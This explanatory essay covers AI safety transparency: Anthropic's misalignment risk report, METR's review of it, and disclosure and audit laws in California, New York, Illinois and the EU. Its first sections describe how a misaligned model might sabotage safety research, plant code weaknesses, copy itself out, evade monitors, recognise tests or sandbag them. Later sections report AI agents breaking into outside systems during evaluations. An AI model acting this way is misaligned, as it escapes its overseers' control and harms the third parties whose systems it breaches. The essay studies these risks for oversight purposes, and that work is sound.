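The August report's longest argument concerns misalignment, here meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. Anthropic describes eight ways a misaligned model with powerful access could help cause a catastrophe. For example, it might deliberately do poor safety research, plant weaknesses in code for later models to use, copy itself to outside computers, or interfere with a government's decisions.

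The report then considers three kinds of misalignment:

| Kind of misalignment | How likely or harmful Anthropic thinks it is | Whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Known from past behaviour | Present, but low expected harm | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and present across most situations | Very unlikely | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and limited to certain situations | Low expected harm | Likely |

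Anthropic also claims that its eight pathways cover the important dangers and that there is little risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned. Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine the checks Anthropic uses to assess and control them. Without that ability, a seriously misaligned model would probably have left visible traces, and Anthropic has found none.

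How much comfort the lack of traces gives depends on how good the checks are. If *m* is the chance of severe hidden misalignment before an assessment, and *d* is the chance that the assessment would detect it, then the chance that remains after a clean result is

m(1 − d) ÷ (m(1 − d) + 1 − m)

Suppose, for illustration, that *m* is 10%. If the assessment would catch 90% of cases, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If it would catch 50%, the chance falls only to about 5%, and if it would catch 10%, the chance is still about 9%. How much a clean result lowers the chance therefore depends heavily on the quality of the checks.

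Anthropic gives several reasons for confidence. Earlier models, trained in similar ways, had shown no severe misalignment across many situations. When the company deliberately trained models to misbehave, their misbehaviour was not subtle. It also tested whether its assessment would still be reliable if models recognised that they were being assessed. After the Hugging Face break-in, however, Anthropic said it had less confidence in what it could learn from the deliberately misaligned models.

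Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public version, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions. Its comments led to minor changes but did not alter any of METR's conclusions.

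Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave much less weight to the safeguards or to the training meant to make the models behave well. However, they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The private examples also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

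Anthropic and METR therefore both reach a rating of "low", but for different reasons. Anthropic's argument relies heavily on the behaviour of its models and the strength of its controls. METR relied mostly on the models' inability to carry out a catastrophic plan, which is the argument that capability gains undermine first. METR's conclusion applies to the models of July 2026, and Anthropic has released more capable ones since. If a future model could carry out such a plan, the same evidence about behaviour and monitoring would no longer support a "low" rating on METR's reasoning.

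The inability argument also shares a weakness with any negative result, which is that a test can miss an ability the model has. For example, a model that deliberately did badly on a test of its hacking or research skills would look less capable than it was. METR can draw on a wide range of evidence about what models do in practice, and it would be surprising if a model hid its abilities in all of it. But that is a judgement about likelihood, which readers can't check by looking up a score.

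Anthropic accepts many of these uncertainties. It warns in the report that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, that their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they grow, and that they may recognize tests more often than it seems. The company also warns that some misalignment that appears only in certain situations may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. It raised its rating for this risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic attributed the change to recent security incidents, including cyberattacks that three of its models carried out during internal tests.

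It still considers severe misalignment across many situations very unlikely. There is evidence for this, but it is indirect, and METR's criticism of the detection methods applies directly to it. If the checks are poor, a long record without serious incidents is weaker evidence than it seems.

A safety case is supposed to limit this kind of damage by combining several lines of defence, but this works only if they fail independently. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is severely misaligned and a 20% chance that monitoring would miss a catastrophic act. Multiplying these gives a 1% risk. But a model skilled enough to hide its misalignment from testers would probably also be better than most at avoiding the monitors. If monitoring would miss 80% of such a model's catastrophic acts, the risk is 4%. Both defences rely on the claim about covert capabilities, so an error in that claim weakens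 both.

### Reporting tests so that others can judge them

Cotra argues that it is too early to talk about verifying companies' safety claims, because the claims are too general for anyone to confirm or refute. She thinks no company has published claims that cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of the underlying evidence, so other scientists can reach their own conclusions.

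In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of AI systems' chemical and biological abilities in documents such as system cards. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard comes with worked examples and a three-page template for developers. Outsiders can use the standard to check whether a report gives enough detail to judge a test.

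The standard's questions work for other dangers too. They show how uneven the evidence on recent models is:

| What STREAM asks about | What a reader should be able to learn | How a recent example does |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | Which danger the test measures, and what result would be alarming | OpenAI describes its Critical hacking level in words, with no score that would mark it |
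| Construction and scoring | What the tasks are and how the testers graded them | AISI describes its 32-step network and counts completed steps |
| Elicitation | Which version the testers used, with which tools and safeguards | AISI says that safeguards were off for its hardest network and discloses the setup error |
| Model performance | The results, the number of runs and the uncertainty | Irregular also counts tasks that GPT-6 Astra solved at least once (20 of 22), which shows ability but not reliability |
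| Baseline | How people or other tools do on the same tasks | Hong and colleagues compared AI help with ordinary internet use |
| Interpretation | How the results led to the conclusion | METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research |

The last row is the hardest to satisfy. A developer can fill in the other five by writing down what it did. To explain how a set of results adds up to "low risk", it has to say what result would have changed that conclusion, ideally before running the test. If it sets the threshold after seeing the model's score, it can always choose one just above that score.

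A high STREAM score means that a developer has described its tests well, not that the tests were good or the model safe. If a company reports a weak test in full detail, readers can at least see that it is weak. But STREAM can't help much with test recognition or grader-pleasing, because a developer can report every setting correctly without knowing that the model behaved differently under test.

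Full reporting is risky in biology because sample questions and detailed results could help an attacker. That risk is a good reason for a developer to keep some of this material from the public, but not to keep it from everyone.

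## What must developers report about safety, and who can check it?

Three US states and the European Union now require developers of the most capable models to report on safety. Developers must publish some of the information and give some to government offices. In Illinois, private auditors will also receive some from 2028. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York and Illinois have copied most of it.

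### What the states require

The state laws apply to "frontier models", meaning those that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, those with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The law lists ten topics for the framework, including how the company decides that a model's abilities are dangerous, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased parameters from theft, and how it manages the risk from models that only its staff use. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

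With each new frontier model, a large developer must also summarise its assessment of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outsiders were involved. A system card can serve as this report, so companies that already published system cards had little to add.

"Catastrophic" here covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Software that leaves penicillin allergies out of patient summaries could harm one patient after another without meeting this definition, so these reports are unlikely to help the hospital much.

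Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. The public has no right to see these summaries. The summaries could cover a system like Anthropic's unreleased Model 2.

New York's RAISE Act is slightly stricter. California lets a developer set a different reasonable schedule for the summaries, but in New York a state office has to agree to it. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic, whereas California requires it to describe only how the company "approaches" them. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* adds that New York's financial regulator will have the power to write further rules. Those rules could specify how much detail is enough, which nobody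 has yet done for California's training-data law.

Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

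The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, offers one way to meet these duties. Companies that sign it send the EU AI Office their full safety framework and, for each new model, a report with the test results and their reasons for accepting the remaining risk. They must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. But they only have to publish summaries, and only if doing so would help to assess or reduce the risk. European officials therefore receive more information than American ones, though the public may receive less.

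Signing is voluntary. In 2025 Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
| For the public | Framework, and a risk summary for each model | The same | The same, with summaries that software can read | Summaries, where they would help with the risk |
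| For officials | Quarterly summaries of risk from internal use | The same, plus ownership and contacts | The same, plus ownership and contacts | Full framework and a report on each model |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Yearly audit of compliance | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
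| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The state figures come mainly from a comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

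California and the EU differ far more in their penalties than in the duties they impose. California's maximum penalty is $1 million, which a company with revenue of $10 billion a year earns in less than an hour. The EU could fine the same company $300 million, or about 11 days' revenue. California's civil penalties also apply only to large developers. A well-funded laboratory with no products to sell would have to publish a basic transparency report if it trained a frontier model, but would face no civil penalty under SB 53 for failing to do so.

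### What counts as an incident

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it was unclear whether California required a report. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's parameters or a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. An incident without injuries can still count if it causes catastrophic damage to property. It also counts if a model, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI would have to be the first to judge whether its agents' behaviour fitted that description.

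The EU code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, whether or not anyone is hurt. OpenAI notified the EU of the break-in under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. The figures will be anonymous and combined, so readers may learn how many incidents companies reported but not which companies had them.

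### Trust but verify

The reasoning behind SB 53 comes from the California report by Bommasani and colleagues and its motto, "trust but verify". Writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Scott Singer and colleagues examined how the approach is working. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they regulate early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for better evidence. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and requires them to disclose what they find. Government bodies are then supposed to check the companies' claims.

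*Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. It comes from AEI, a think tank that usually favours light regulation.

ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The text of the law supports this objection. It prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith, but gives no official a specific right to test a model or inspect a company's records. Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step, but they also conclude that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that it receives enough information about serious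 incidents.

SB 53 also gives companies a reason to be vague. The state can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a promise to stop training at a particular test score carries a legal risk that a promise to "consider appropriate measures" does not. The law counteracts this a little by requiring developers to explain changes to their frameworks, so a company that weakens a specific promise has to do so in public.

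Most companies' safety promises were already weak when SB 53 took effect. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Companies generally did not state in numbers how much risk they would accept, what level of AI ability would lead them to pause development, or how they would look for dangers nobody had yet thought of. None committed to letting outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

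These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more than it promises. But under SB 53, the attorney general can enforce the written framework. If that framework doesn't promise evaluators independence, the company can edit their reports without violating it.

### Where federal law stands

The US has no federal law of this kind. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would not override stronger state laws.

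Three proposals differ in how much they would leave to AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

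Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic called this wording imprecise and said it would rewrite it.

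For now, the federal government reviews new frontier models only if developers agree. Latham & Watkins notes that President Trump set up this voluntary process by executive order in June 2026. His administration has also strongly opposed state laws on AI developers, but Illinois passed one a month after the order.

### The EU starts asking questions

Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to reduce a risk, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also fine companies that give misleading answers. At a press briefing on 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall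 publicly in connection with specific incidents.

The office first used its powers on 24 August, when it sent a "Simple request for information". Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received one. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv. Mätzler, whose firm represents some of the developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies whose models pose systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under the Act.

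In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the AI Office had asked about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about two incidents from the summer, the Hugging Face break-in and one in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The two companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. It is unclear whether the requests Euronews reported were the August requests or later ones.

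Neither the Commission nor the companies appear to have published any of the answers, so the public cannot tell whether the office has learned more than is already in the companies' system cards and risk reports.

Doubts about the Act's scope and limited resources could constrain what the AI Office achieves. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act applies to models that companies place on the European market, whereas the OpenAI agents were taking part in an evaluation. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

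Under European Commission guidance, the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with companies. Engineers may speak more freely in a dialogue than in an answer that could lead to a fine, but outsiders cannot judge how hard the officials pressed.

### How deeply an auditor can look

Checkers could also come from outside government. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that independent auditors use confidential information to verify companies' safety and security claims. It defines four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

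Level 1 resembles the best outside testing that companies now arrange. The auditor has limited time and access, studies particular systems, and takes much of what the company says on trust. At Level 2, the auditor receives more confidential information, examines how the company is run as well as its models, and relies less on the company's statements. Level 3 requires still deeper access over a longer period. At Level 4, the auditor checks continuously, using methods designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive it. This would make the checks strong enough to support an international treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

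The access an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. An auditor repeating a published test may need only the model, with the same settings and with safeguards switched off if the developer tested it that way. An auditor checking whether the company followed its framework needs records of its decisions and interviews with the people who made them. To rule out a secret model, the auditor would have to account for the company's computing power, since a company hiding a model would also leave it out of its documents.

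It also matters who chooses the evidence. Suppose a company made 1,000 decisions under its framework in a year and broke its own rules in ten of them. An auditor who examined 50 decisions at random would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one violation. If the company picked the 50, it could leave out all ten violations.

The Illinois audit gives the auditor good access to documents, covering all the materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law. The company may insist that the auditor read them on its premises, without taking notes or copies. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make payment depend on the result.

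Under the Illinois law, an auditor checks whether the company has complied, which mostly means whether it wrote the required documents and followed its own framework. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass every year. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in the report, but the law doesn't require an independent judgement of whether the company's models are dangerous.

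Qualified auditors will also be scarce. Latham & Watkins expect that traditional auditors may know too little about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that California has passed measures to set standards for AI auditors and create a state register, and that Virginia has ordered a study of licensing.

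The Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors to accounting firms, which stake their reputations on their clients' figures. It cites Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's accounts and collapsed after the fraud came to light. But the risk of ruin did not prevent the bad audit. Like Arthur Andersen, an AI auditor in Illinois will depend on fees from a client that can hire another auditor the next year.

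### Evidence that readers can't see

A reviewer with good access can still publish a report that outside readers can't check. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR used internal data to estimate how fast the company's models were improving. It concluded that on well-specified tasks the models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too.

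That is a serious reason, because if the evidence showed which uses of AI speed up research the most, publishing it could worsen the risk that METR was assessing. But the same details would be commercially valuable, so Anthropic would have had a motive to withhold them even if they posed no danger. An outsider who sees only the redacted report can't tell how much each reason contributed.

Readers of such a report still learn what METR concluded, that it saw the evidence, and that Anthropic allowed an uncomfortable finding to appear. But they can't check whether METR interpreted the data correctly or whether another reviewer would have reached a different estimate. Redactions can also hide bad news, as with the examples missing from the public version of Anthropic's risk report.

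The state laws allow redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. These rules apply to documents that the company publishes to comply with the law, so they don't cover a voluntary report by METR. SB 53 doesn't require a company to routinely send the original to an official. Even in Illinois, where the auditor reads everything, the state receives the redacted version of the audit report.

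A regulator could reduce the problem by reading the full text and stating whether the redactions were justified and whether the evidence supports the conclusion. A second reviewer with the same access could do much the same. Readers would still have to trust the reviewers, but they would no longer rely on a single organisation whose access depends on the company's goodwill.

### Who is free to talk

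Outside evaluators often depend on a company's staff to tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

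The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but he said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, since the researchers may have broken a rule that made it too hard to tell an evaluator what it needed to know. To judge, an outsider would have to see the policies, what the researchers sent, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches unrelated to safety. Either way, employees at any company who read about the case may now check with a lawyer before answering an evaluator's question, and the evaluator would find it hard to notice anything they left out.

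SB 53 protects employees whose jobs involve the risk of critical safety incidents if they report dangers to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has a similar list of permitted recipients, while the RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protections. In Europe, the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers.

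Evaluators are not fully independent either. Companies usually decide which evaluators to invite, what to show them and how long to give them, and a critical evaluator may not be invited back. The experts also come from a small pool. Since working on the Carnegie report, one member of its writing group has joined Anthropic, another the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge to places that need it, but they also mean that people who assess a company may hope to work there. The Illinois rules on financial interests would not prevent that.

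### Proofs that keep the evidence secret

Cryptography might eventually let a developer prove some claims without showing anyone the underlying files. The simplest tool is a commitment. The developer runs a file, such as a model's parameters, through a function that produces a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint. If the developer later changes the file, the fingerprint no longer matches. An inspector could use this to check that the model the developer sells is the one an evaluator tested.

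A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone ran a stated calculation correctly on files they had committed to, without revealing the files. A developer could in principle use one to prove that a particular dataset and training program produced its model, or that the model scored 85% on a sealed set of questions.

Proofs of training are difficult to use for frontier models because they take so long to compute. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, one step for a model with a trillion parameters would take almost three years on the same equipment, and a full training run has many thousands of steps.

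Proofs about a finished model's answers take much less computation. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang needed less than 15 minutes to prove that a language model with 13 billion parameters had processed a text correctly. At that rate, one machine could cover a test with 500 short answers in about five days. Frontier models are much larger and often write long chains of reasoning, so a proof of a full safety evaluation would take far more computation.

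Even a proof that took little compute would leave a lot unchecked. Proving that a model was trained on a certain dataset doesn't show what the dataset contains, or whether the company trained another model it didn't disclose. Proving a test score doesn't show that the test is a good one, and the proof would still be valid if the model behaved well because it recognised the test.

An inspector can use less compute by repeating only parts of the training. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud propose that the developer save copies of the model during training and give them to the inspector with the data. The inspector then re-runs some segments and checks that each leads from one saved copy to the next. This takes a fraction of the compute used for the original training run, but the developer has to trust the inspector with the data and the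 parameters.

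## Should rules ask for data, for evidence of performance, or for both?

Inspecting a dataset and testing a finished system take different experts and different kinds of access. Lawmakers can require either or both. People who disagree about which should come first are usually worried about different harms.

### The case for data first

A novelist whose book was taken from a pirate library to train a model has the same complaint however well the model works. No performance test can resolve that complaint, so rights holders want developers to disclose what they took. Gebru, Bender and two co-authors made a similar demand in 2023, with data workers in mind as well as artists and writers.

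Two staff members of Open Future accept that the EU's public summary may not show a particular person whether a developer used her data, but they still want the summaries to be complete. They argue that if complete summaries confirm that every leading model comes from much the same public material, lawmakers should look beyond copyright disputes and share the value fairly enough to sustain the public sources that models depend on. A levy on all developers would be one way to do this without tracing individual books.

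Researchers have a separate reason to want the data, since they cannot study a model properly from its parameters alone. The Open Source Initiative makes this argument, and Mozilla judges open releases by the Initiative's standard. Bommasani and colleagues add that the wider public has reasons too, because information about how a developer acquired its data can reveal child sexual abuse material, sources that an attacker could poison, or exclusive licences that shut out competitors. The first two affect safety, so even someone who cares only about dangerous models has some reason to ask about data.

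### The case for safety practices and test results first

AISI found by testing GPT-6 Astra that the model would take over a hardened company network. Officials could not have learned this from any description of the model's training data. Anthropic's proposal, which leaves out training data, is about severe harms of this kind. Anthropic argues that companies could withdraw their voluntary disclosures as models become more powerful, and that mandatory ones would help policymakers decide whether they need stricter rules.

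The worry about voluntary disclosure was realistic. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published any safety test results, and that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. The article argues that outsiders can spot mistakes in a company's tests, and that biosecurity experts and officials need early warning of dangerous abilities to prepare defences. It notes that people with very different views on AI support more transparency, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Dean Ball, then a White House adviser. Support is broad partly because disclosure leaves companies free to decide what to do, which Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy presents as an advantage.

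The California report supports both demands. Bommasani and colleagues want more openness about how developers acquire data, as well as about safety practices, security and testing before release.

Anthropic opposes rigid government standards because evaluation methods become outdated within months. This is a good reason to keep specific tests out of law, but a weaker reason to let companies decide what they have to prove, since a law can require evidence for a claim without naming the test.

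### The case for proof that the product works

Many arguments about AI policy assume that the systems work. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) calls this the functionality assumption and argues that it is often false. One of its examples is MIDAS, a system that wrongly flagged more than 20,000 people in Michigan for unemployment benefit fraud. One man it flagged went bankrupt, and the state took two years to clear him.

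Even critics of AI can assume that it works. Audits of hiring software, for example, usually check whether it selects enough people from protected groups, but rarely whether it can identify good employees. Raji and colleagues argue that a product that doesn't work has no benefits for a regulator to weigh against its harms, and should not be on the market.

"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" sorts 283 reported failures from 2012 to 2021 into four groups: impossible tasks (such as inferring criminality from a face), engineering mistakes, failures that appear only after release, and false or misleading claims. In one case of the last kind, the American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's face-recognition product on members of Congress at its default confidence threshold, and it wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon replied that police should require at least 95% confidence, but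 its own promotional material had used 80% or 85%.

This approach has a practical advantage because consumer-protection, warranty and fraud law already cover products that fail. Raji and colleagues write, "Where AI doesn't work, suddenly regulatory authority is easy to find." They found product liability less promising because they knew of no successful claim over defective software.

A collection of reported failures can't show what share of AI products fail. The paper's view of fears about losing control of AI is also outdated. It calls them "extremely premature", arguing that they presuppose systems that can carry out whatever objective people give them. Four years later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Frontier models can now be capable enough to be dangerous while still being unreliable at ordinary work.

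Raji and colleagues also admit they have no precise definition of "working". Neither fitness for the intended use nor meeting the vendor's claims is a complete definition, because some intended uses are impossible and a vendor can choose claims that don't matter to the buyer. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which reprinted their list of failures, warns that some problems appear only in realistic use, so even an informative test of a model may not support firm statements about the product.

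### What advertising law requires

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, already applies part of this approach to advertising. It can act against a misleading claim without showing that the company meant to deceive. In a policy statement, the FTC (1984) added that a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. If a company advertises that tests prove something, it must have those tests. Otherwise, the evidence it needs depends on factors including the harm a false claim would do, the cost of gathering evidence and what experts consider reasonable.

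A company can therefore break the law with a claim that turns out to be true. Suppose a vendor tests its software on 20 patient files, finds no omitted allergies, and advertises an omission rate below 1%. That result rules out only rates above about 14%, so the vendor has no adequate basis for the claim. If a larger test later showed a true rate of 0.5%, the FTC might decide not to sue, but the new test would not excuse the original advertisement.

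In April 2025 the FTC applied the rule to Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent testing put the tool's accuracy on general-purpose text at 53%, which an FTC official called no better than a coin toss. The agency's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) instead describes the 53% as the share of non-academic AI-written text that the tool's model classified correctly. The result is far below 98% under either description, but under the second, a fair comparison with a coin toss would also require the rate at which the tool wrongly flagged human writing.

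Workado had also claimed that it developed the tool with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing, which would explain the failure that the test revealed. A buyer who had known this would have had good reason to test the tool on blog posts. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) says that companies will probably need information about both testing and training to support their performance claims.

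Workado settled, and the FTC later finalized the order. The company may not advertise how well its detection products work without evidence sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". It must keep that evidence and post a description of it online. The order requires no payment, but each violation could cost up to $53,088. If regulators applied the timeliness requirement to frontier models, a developer could not rely on tests of an old version to advertise a new one.

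This kind of law has two weaknesses as a form of transparency. It covers only what companies claim, so a developer can avoid it by promising little or speaking vaguely. The evidence also usually stays private. The FTC asks individual companies for it confidentially, and Workado had to post a description because of its settlement, not because of the general rule.

The FTC has since narrowed its approach to AI but still acts against false claims, according to *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026). In December 2025 it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, because the possibility of misuse alone did not make the tool illegal. But in August the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 in total. The firms had advertised an AI service that they said targeted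 advertisements using conversations picked up by people's devices. The FTC alleged that the service consisted of resold email lists. None of the cases DiResta describes involves a frontier developer.

The agency may also begin to police AI systems' outputs. In a proposed policy statement, the FTC (2026) suggested that companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort those outputs to serve undisclosed ideological aims. DiResta notes that under the proposal a wrong answer would not by itself break the law, but misrepresenting how often a system gives wrong answers could. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. Their objection is weaker against a rule like the one in Workado, where the company chose the claim and a test could check it.

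### Does disclosure change what companies do?

Some critics doubt that publishing information achieves much, whatever the information covers. *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) argues that people wrongly equate seeing a system with understanding and governing it, and lists ten limits of transparency as an ideal.

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, the legal scholars Ben-Shahar and Schneider draw on evidence from borrowing, medical consent and contracts. They attribute the failure of mandated disclosure to the politics behind disclosure laws, the incentives of the companies that have to comply, and people's limited ability to use what they receive. Ben-Shahar (2014) summarizes the argument in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, writing that disclosure "cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider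 (2015) propose instead that policymakers work out which problems need real regulation and what kind would help.

Their critics disagree about where they go wrong. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* argues that they overreach and ignore many situations in which disclosure seems to work. Another reviewer in The Regulatory Review accepts that disclosure fails but blames the lack of regulation behind it, calling disclosure a "fig leaf". Shen and colleagues cite a study of 18 disclosure policies, which found that such policies were frequently ineffective, partly because of loopholes, but concluded that they could work if they suited the people meant to use them.

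Much of this criticism concerns documents for ordinary consumers, such as loan terms, but the main readers of AI disclosures are experts. *Transparent to whom* argues that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience. Groups such as METR and the AI Accountability Lab provide that audience for AI, but their influence is uneven. Microsoft's summary for Phi-4 kept its low grades, but the company said it had improved Copilot's election answers after an outside test found errors. This may be because correcting an answer carries less legal risk than naming data sources, though two cases from one company can't establish a pattern.

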